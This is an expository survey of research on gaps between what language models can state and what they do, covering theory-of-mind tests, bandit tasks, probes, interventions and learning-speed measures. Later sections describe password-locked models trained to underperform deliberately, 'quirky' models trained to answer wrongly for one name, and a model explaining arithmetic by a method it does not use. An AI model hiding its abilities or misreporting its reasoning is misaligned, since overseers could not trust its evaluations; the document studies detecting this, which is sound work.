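A model that defines a sunk cost may be repeating a definition it has read. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 1,147 new two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

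| Model | What the character is aware of | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so far below this that it must have been repeating the same mistake, probably judging the characters as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and it gave the same answer after reasoning step by step.

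GPT-4o may not have worked out that the neighbour was unaware of the snake until someone asked, as Stich suggested of the men and the enlarged pupils. In that case, it did not ignore something it already knew.

The effect of reminders supports this reading. When Gu and colleagues added GPT-4o's own answer about awareness to the prompt, its accuracy rose to 82.8% for predicting actions and 42.2% for judging them. General advice to think step by step helped less with predictions (62.8%). According to *Applying theory of mind*, a blog post by Ai2, the institute behind the test, combining a reminder with guided reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 93.5% for predictions and 94.7% for judgments.

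Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, give two explanations for such gaps. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have that reasoning but fail to use it under ordinary conditions. In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was right about awareness 99.4% of the time and about actions 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on actions to 63.2%.

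The researchers point out that such a recovery shows the model can do better, but not that it already had all the necessary knowledge, because the help may have supplied some of it. This kind of help is also not always enough. On a harder test about how people's mental states change over time, the researchers gave models a correct table of those states, and the Llama model still got only 22.0% of the questions right, with seven or eight options per question.

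The size of the gap also depends on the testing procedure. Gu and colleagues had found 88.1% and 38.5% for the same Llama model on the same stories, a gap of about 50 points instead of 70.

GPT-5 does much better on a more familiar test. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it had to say where a character would look for an object that had been moved without her knowledge. It gave almost all the probability to the place where she wrongly believed the object was. GPT-5 can therefore predict an action from a belief. It may fail in Gu's stories because nothing in them draws attention to the belief. It may also do well on the classic test simply because it has seen many versions of it.

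### Finding the best button and pressing another

In Mary's case, the model has to identify her awareness as relevant. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed that step in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by having the model write down the relevant calculation just before it acted.

Their task was a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The player has 50 turns to press buttons that pay out different amounts on average, and must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A well-known strategy, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score. In its standard form this is

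average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The player presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has n = 0 and so an infinite score, which means that it comes first.

In an example prompt from the study, the first five button presses gave rewards of 0.3 for green, 0.1 for blue, −0.5 for orange, 0.5 for red and 0.24 for green again. UCB next chooses yellow, which is still untried. A greedy player, who chooses only among buttons already tried, would press red.

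The researchers told Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it still made the greedy choice in 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the right one in only 21%. Since the instructions told it to follow the scores, the greedy choices can't be defended as a reasonable preference for a safe reward.

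The model's main problem was that it tried too few new buttons. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. Further training with rewards also made smaller Gemma 2 models explore more, though still not enough.

*PaperGuide* (2026) found a related weakness in Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, using a version of the task with three buttons. The model reasoned correctly on only 13.7% of steps, and on those steps it pressed the right button 41.6% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from random pressing. Among newer models, *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all of three options within the first turns, while Qwen3 with 32 billion weights often tried only one or two. Some newer models therefore explore well, but that experiment did not check whether they could state a good strategy, so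 it is unclear whether the gap between stating a strategy and applying it has closed.

### Both gaps in a current model

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, looked for failures in both directions on the same items. They took 19,663 situations from simulated homes, customer service, web browsing and similar tasks. For each one they asked a model what it should do next and, separately, asked factual questions such as what it was carrying or whether the last action had worked. These are the results for GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The figures in brackets are what one would expect if success on the facts and success on the action were unrelated:

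| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4% (83.4%) | 9.9% (10.9%) |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0% (5.0%) | 1.7% (0.7%) |

About 85% of GPT-6.1's wrong actions came after it had answered every factual question correctly, largely because it did so in 94.3% of situations. It chose wrongly less often when it had the facts right (about 10% of situations) than when it did not (30%).

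A model may also act wrongly after answering correctly because the questions left out something important, since two situations can share the same answers and still call for different actions. Li and colleagues therefore generated situations in which the answers determine the right action, and tested faster models that choose without writing out their reasoning. Some of these models answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when given a list of the facts. When they had to work out the facts from the full record and choose an action at the same time, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding their own answers to the prompt recovered 15 to 28 points, and a short program that combined those answers chose the right action at least 96% of the time.

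The researchers also changed some of the stated policies, which are rules rather than facts about a situation. Models read the changes correctly but acted on them in only 22% to 72% of cases, depending on the model.

### Descriptions that affect behaviour

A model may fail to apply a rule it can state, but what it has read about a behaviour can still affect how it later recognises or learns that behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

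The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time. To do this, it had to connect the German replies with a description it had read only in training. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and it is "out of context" because the description was not in the prompt.

The model already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the result is less striking than it looks. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of them.

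In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. The model already trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven. Training on descriptions of Axolotl seems to have made its habit easier to learn. However, the ordinary model had skipped that first stage of training, which also made replies shorter. A comparison with a model trained on descriptions of other chatbots would have been more convincing.

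Even here, what the model said about itself did not always match how it behaved. It called itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds and less often after that, although it behaved more and more like Axolotl. It may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions.

Imran and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms. The model might infer a description from the replies and then look up the matching name, or the name and description might be so close together in the network that activating one activates the other. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies could help distinguish the two mechanisms, since simple association should still produce the name of the chatbot that would have written them.

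### One store or two

Some models apply rules they cannot state, and others state rules they do not apply. These gaps show that tests of what a model states and tests of what it does measure partly different things, but they do not show that a model has two separate stores of knowledge. A sore throat can stop a pianist from singing a tune, and a broken finger can stop him from playing it, even if he has only one memory of the tune.

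Suppose a model has a single store that contains every rule in a test. It states a rule correctly 90% of the time and applies it correctly 80% of the time, and the two kinds of failure are independent. It will then state but not apply 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the rules, and apply but not state 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of them. Both gaps appear even though the store contains every rule.

GPT-6.1 failed both tests on the same item slightly more often than it would have if the failures were unrelated. A shared store with a few missing items would produce this result, but so would two separate stores that both lacked the hardest items.

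Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, provide some evidence that a model can have information and not use it. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, move through a small maze. In three cases they examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into the wall. They also used its activations to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate which positions it preferred. After it reasoned, its moves fitted these estimates better, although its position had become harder to read from the activations. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the model's use of information more than the information itself. However, the preference estimates were poor. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2% of its moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

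A model may store its knowledge of some rules separately from its ability to apply them. For example, it could have memorised the definition of a haiku from an encyclopaedia and learned to write haiku from poems, with little connection between the two. This is less plausible for Mary and the crisps, because the model has to work out what Mary knows from a new story, and may do so when answering one question but not the other.

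Davies's test of revision is one way to look for a connection between the rule a model states and the forecasts it makes. An examiner could train the till model on sentences saying that shoppers now respond to prices ending in 49 instead of 99, without showing it any new sales. The examiner would then ask for forecasts. If the forecast jump in sales moved from 2.99 to 2.49, training on the sentences would have changed whatever produces the forecasts. If the model repeated the new rule but its forecasts stayed the same, its statements and forecasts would be at least partly separate, although the training might have taught it only what to say.

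## Looking for the rule inside the network

Training the till model on new sentences about prices would be an indirect way to test whether its statements and forecasts have a common cause. Researchers with access to a network can investigate more directly by reading its activations while it makes a forecast, or by changing the activations and checking whether the forecast changes too.

### How a probe works

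Suppose an examiner wants to know whether the till model registers that a price is just below a round number. She runs 2,000 lines of till records through the model, saves the activations just before each sales forecast, and labels each line "yes" or "no". She then trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the formula

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

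where h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each of them and b is a constant. A computer adjusts w and b until the formula gives high probabilities for the "yes" lines and low ones for the rest. The till model itself stays the same. Finally, she tests the probe on lines that she left out of the training.

A probe's high score can mean very little. If 12% of the lines have such a price, a probe that always answers "no" is right 88% of the time, so a score of 90% is barely better. Agarwal's probe for banned ingredients had the same weakness.

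Even a probe score of 100% would not show that the till model treats these prices as a group. The price is in the model's input, so the activations probably preserve some trace of "2.99", and the probe can learn by itself which traces come from prices ending in 99.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

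| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

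Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but has only one tag in the control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation, unlike real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its method looked unselective by this measure, although its other experiments suggested the opposite.

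A control works best if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states, copied from a written chain of reasoning, would lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat these controls, so they had detected more than position.

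According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the network genuinely encodes a property. The network may still never use that property.

### When a probe finds nothing

Probes reveal more when the network has to work out the information itself. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. Researchers have trained networks, most famously Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing them the board. Such a network could predict legal moves by keeping track of which pieces are where.

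How an examiner describes the board can affect whether a probe finds it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues got different results when they described the pieces by their usual colours than when they swapped the colours according to whose turn it was. An examiner who tried only the less successful description would have underestimated what the network tracked.

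A failed probe shows that one kind of classifier could not find a particular description in one layer. The information might be in another layer, or in a form that a linear formula cannot capture. The failure is better evidence that the information is absent if stronger probes also fail on every layer, and if the same procedure finds other information that the examiner knows is there.

### Alice, Bob and the truth

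Probes can find correct information in a model that gives wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. In one test, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 but accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

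The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. For Alice, the truth and the model's answer agree, so a probe might learn to detect either one, but Bob's prompts separate the two. In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the truth, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's answer.

In the hardest test, the probes learned from Alice's easy questions and then had to judge Bob's hard ones. The researchers measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one. The best method managed 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

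(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76.

On questions of ordinary difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

If the till model's developers had trained it to hide what it had learned about prices, a probe might find the answer in the same way. But Mallen's models still had to answer correctly for Alice, so they needed to work out the truth. A model trained always to be wrong might not work it out.

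The experiment also shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about what a model uses. On the hardest test, a standard probe recovered 68% of the gap, and one based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements recovered 69%. But changing the activations along the second probe's direction affected the models' answers far more than changing them along the first's.

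### Changing an internal state

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million features, which are units that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. They then traced which features contributed to an answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the original model's activations.

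Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace suggested that it first went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California.

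The same method can test for the common internal cause that Davies's criterion requires. Suppose the examiner subtracts the till model's activations for coffee at 3.00 from those for coffee at 2.99, then adds the difference to the model's activations while it forecasts sales of tea at 4.00. If one internal state causes the jump for every product, the forecast should rise as though the tea cost 3.99, and the difference between the model's weekend and weekday forecasts should stay the same. If the model has memorised each product separately, adding the difference for coffee should not have this effect on tea.

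She would still have to find out what the state represents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in an earlier Claude model that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature might have been for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it fully. Similarly, if the till model's state is also active at 2.60, it probably has more to do with the first digit than with prices just below a round number.

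When the researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not what the feature does at its normal strength. Experiments on editing facts raised a similar problem, because changing one part of a network can change an answer that normally comes from another part.

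An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step route through Texas. If the shortcut had been stronger, Claude might still have answered "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed, and the researchers could have wrongly concluded that it never used them. To rule out such backups, they would have to suppress every route at once, including any they had not found.

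### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps, building on an analysis in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that work in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

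Together, the paths give 95. In simplified form, the answer is the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is closest to 92. It is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction without changing the answer.

At school, children add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens column. Claude does not need to carry the 1 with this method, because its estimate is based on the whole numbers and already includes the extra ten.

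However, when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They also traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the school method.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Its explanation describes a correct method of addition, but not the method it uses. An examiner who checked only whether the stated method gives the right answer would miss the difference.

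The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also appeared in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period of 38 to 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so had to end at about minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

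This is good evidence that one internal cause contributes to both ordinary sums and journal dates. Claude seems to have a common cause for one entry in an addition table, "6 and 9 give a last digit of 5", but the evidence does not show one for addition as a whole. As with Evans's hundred sentences, the result depends on which rule the examiner is testing for.

We can be less sure that Claude does no carrying at all. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful traces capture a small fraction of what the model does, so they could have missed a carrying process. The evidence for the two paths is stronger because the researchers could see them and change the output by intervening.

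Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models combine these points much as one adds hours on a clock face. An examiner looking for Claude's two paths in these models might not recognise this method as addition.

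### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without using the rule the examiner expects. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average.

The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

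F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned this law, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small number of correct forces and asked it for the rest. A network that already relied on forces should have learned this easily, but its answers were poor.

The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law in the answers of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities. But such a search can return a formula for almost any set of answers, so the five formulas may describe the network's errors rather than laws that it applied.

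Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. Every network's best guess was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. But when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the board it produced often had some pieces wrong yet still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently learned "enough of" the board for its original training task.

They also trained networks to predict labels that had been assigned to boards at random, then checked whether the networks gave the same label to two lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves did no better at this than one that started untrained (0.703 against 0.708).

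These results show that the networks could not readily use Newton's law or the Othello board for new tasks, but the networks may still have had a general rule. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa's orbit model failed partly because of how it received positions. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly.

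Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training. They also varied how many earlier positions the networks could see, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of information:

| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

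With 100 positions, the network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. With only two, it can hardly fit an ellipse, but it can use the approximation

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration depends on the force, so this network had good reason to compute forces.

An examiner who looked only for Newton's law might have concluded that the first network had no proper rule, even though it predicted orbits more accurately than the second. The same problem of mismatched concepts came up with the till model. Liu and colleagues point out that a probe can find only what the examiner already knows to look for.

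The researchers did not change the networks' internal representations of ellipses or forces, so the networks may have encoded them without using them. The scores of about 0.9 are a reason for caution, because the researchers themselves say that each of these scores was for the rule the network was not mainly using.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Interventions can also reveal an ability before ordinary prompts do. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data.

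With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Directly strengthening the internal signals for "blue" and "small" worked in every run after about 6,000 steps. A prompt that asked for an exaggerated shade of blue worked from about the same point.

The same push towards blue did not work when the researchers tried it earlier in training, so the model must have learned something by step 6,000 that made it effective. The intervention alone therefore does not explain the ability.

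In another experiment, Park and colleagues took the part of a fully trained model that processes prompts and put it into copies from earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then began to work at roughly the same point in training as interventions did. Later training therefore seems mainly to have taught the model to connect prompts with an ability it already had. Something similar may have happened in the Qwen3 model that chose according to its preferences before it could report them.

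In a test with photographs of celebrities, the researchers left pictures of women wearing hats out of the training data. Ordinary prompts never seemed to produce such pictures within 2 million training steps, but interventions did, so the gap did not close. A failed prompt therefore does not show that an ability is absent, however long the model has trained. A failed intervention is better evidence of absence, but the examiner may have changed the wrong thing.

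### Turning activations into words

Probes and interventions require the examiner to guess the rule first. Some newer methods instead produce a description in plain English. Anthropic introduced one of them, the natural language autoencoder, in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works. One modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

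The score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the score was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. In their example, a description names the kind of word that activates the state, such as "sorry", and then gives the state's supposed purpose, breaking bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part, so the second could be false without lowering the score.

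Anthropic's own tests partly support this criticism. When its researchers deleted claims from the descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one, so the training partly rewards false claims that are close to the truth. The tests covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with that text.

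The descriptions can still suggest hypotheses for other methods to check. In one case, they indicated that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

Researchers can also intervene on a model by editing a description of its activations. When Claude was about to write a line of verse, the verbaliser's description mentioned ending it with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but they want researchers to test claims about a state's purpose separately. They add that such tests are hardest for hidden goals, where they matter most, because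 nobody has an independent record of a hidden goal in a real model.

A verbaliser's explanation could come from its own training instead of the activation it describes. Suppose a verbaliser describes the till model's state before the coffee forecast as "a price just under a round number, which shoppers see as a bargain". The price may well come from the activation, but the remark about shoppers might not. Anthropic first trains its verbalisers on summaries written by Claude, which was trained on plenty of text about marketing. Similar training could give this verbaliser the textbook explanation, even though the till model was trained on no such text. Even if the whole description were right, a separately trained copy of the till model would have written it, so the till model itself might still be unable to state the rule.

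A description that leaves out a rule is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Each of Anthropic's autoencoders reads one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and its reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variation in that layer. The rule might be in the missing part, or in a layer that the autoencoder does not read.

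## How fast a model learns to answer as a measure of what it already knew

An examiner can also find out what the till model knows by training it to answer questions and counting how many examples it needs. Suppose she fine-tunes it on five questions about the shop's customers, each with the correct answer, and it then answers 50 questions about other products correctly. Five examples could hardly have taught it the other 50 answers, so it probably picked up that knowledge from the till records and only had to learn how to express it. If it had needed 5,000 examples, she would suspect that it had learned the answers from them.

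Psychologists used learning speed in this way long before neural networks. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his study of memory in 1885, found that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. The difference is called savings:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn.

If a woman needs 20 readings to memorise a list and 14 to relearn it years later, her savings are 30%, even if she could not recall any of it just before relearning.

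Savings can reveal knowledge that people do not know they have. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes research on people adopted from Korea who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands. They had no conscious memory of Korean but relearned to tell its sounds apart unusually fast.

### Measuring what a model absorbs

To compare how much two models had to learn, researchers can count in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that answer is

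loss = −log₂ p.

If the model assigns the answer a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and 0.93 gives about 0.1. The unit comes from data compression. Two people with identical copies of the model could send each other the answer using about as many bits as the loss, because they can reserve the shortest codes for the most probable answers.

Now suppose the examiner trains the model on n examples, one at a time, and records its loss on each answer just before training on it. The sum is the sequential code length:

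code length = loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ.

This is the amount of data needed to send all the answers if the sender and receiver train their copies of the model in the same way after each one. It includes the extra data needed while the model is still learning, and the data needed for any uncertainty that remains after it has learned everything it can.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, separate the two by choosing a target loss, ε, that counts as solving the task. Their surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

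surplus description length = sum over the examples of max(0, expected loss − ε).

The sum continues until the model reaches the target. If the examples run out first, the result is only a lower bound.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the loss that the model actually reaches instead of a target:

excess description length = code length − n × final test loss.

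An examiner measures the model's test loss on new questions after training, which may take several passes through the examples. The result estimates how many bits of generalizable information the model has absorbed from the examples. The examiner can calculate it for a training set of any size.

### Four models with eight examples each

Here are four invented models that learn to answer yes-or-no questions. All figures are in bits:

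| Model | Losses on the eight examples | Code length | 8 × final test loss | Excess description length | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, then 0.1 five times | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 eight times | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 eight times | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both start by guessing. A's final loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.93 for the right answer, and B's to about 0.66. A improved more than B while absorbing less information, as one would expect if A already had most of what it needed.

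Excess description length covers only what a model has learned so far. B's figure would be much higher if it included everything B still has to learn. With a target loss of 0.1, A's surplus description length is also 1.4 bits, but B's is at least 6.0 bits and would keep growing with more examples.

Model C trained on answers chosen by coin toss. It could learn nothing that would help with new questions, so its excess description length is zero. Model D's is also zero, because it could answer the questions before training. A low value therefore suggests unlocked knowledge only if the model also improved a lot.

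The result also depends on how the examiner trains the model. If she adjusts the model too little after each example, one that could have learned like A may produce losses like B's. She should use the same settings for every model she compares. With only eight examples, chance also affects the result, and Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting a margin of error.

### Bringing back a hidden ability

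Researchers can test whether a few examples unlock an ability by first hiding that ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion weights to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password.

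The four tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On the first three, training on 512 demonstrations worked little better than training on 4. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on those tasks, but the exam questions took a few hundred.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the exam took longer to learn because each answer is only one letter, while the other tasks need whole solutions. When the model has no idea which of four options is right, the letter carries 2 bits, whereas a long program can carry hundreds. Counting examples therefore exaggerates the difference between the tasks, which is one reason to count bits instead.

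The demonstrations could restore abilities they did not cover. Examples from one area of maths fully restored performance in the others, and in a model locked on both maths and coding, examples of one also helped with the other. Transfer was weaker for some exam subjects. As a check, the researchers also trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks. The models could learn little from those answers, so the training itself may have partly unlocked them.

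A password-based lock may be unusually easy to undo. The researchers had also just trained the models to do these tasks well, so the abilities may have been easier to bring out than naturally hidden ones. In a separate experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added later.

All the locked models had the ability, so the experiment shows that hidden abilities can come back quickly, but not that an ability that appears quickly must have been hidden. Judging whether it was hidden also requires knowing how fast models learn abilities they lack. If 90% of hidden abilities appeared within four examples, but 30% of absent ones did too, fast learning would only triple the odds that the ability was there before.

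In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models whose abilities are harder to bring out. According to a blog post of the same name about the study, prompts alone could reveal the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked for the new kind of model.

### How little information unlocking takes

*Bits That Count*, a companion to Donoway's paper, found that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of a model's best performance. The pattern held for several model families and for tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

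This reasoning can be circular, because a researcher might decide that a model already had an ability just because it learned quickly. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then trained them on the target task. The first round of training reduced the information needed for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had supplied the prior knowledge themselves, they knew that it caused the difference.

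The way learning unfolds can also give a clue. When a model is only unlocking an ability, each further example tends to add less information per example on average. When it has to learn a task with many separate parts, the average can rise first. Donoway and colleagues show why with a simplified task that has K equally common parts. Seeing one example of a part lowers the loss on that part by Δ bits. After n examples, the excess description length per example is about

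(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 parts and Δ = 1, this gives 0.09 bits per example after 20 examples, 0.30 after 180 and 0.10 after 1,000. The figure is low at first because the model has seen too few parts to do well on new questions, and low again later because most examples repeat parts it has already learned. Real tasks rarely divide so neatly into parts, but a rise like this in bits per example is a sign that the model is learning something new.

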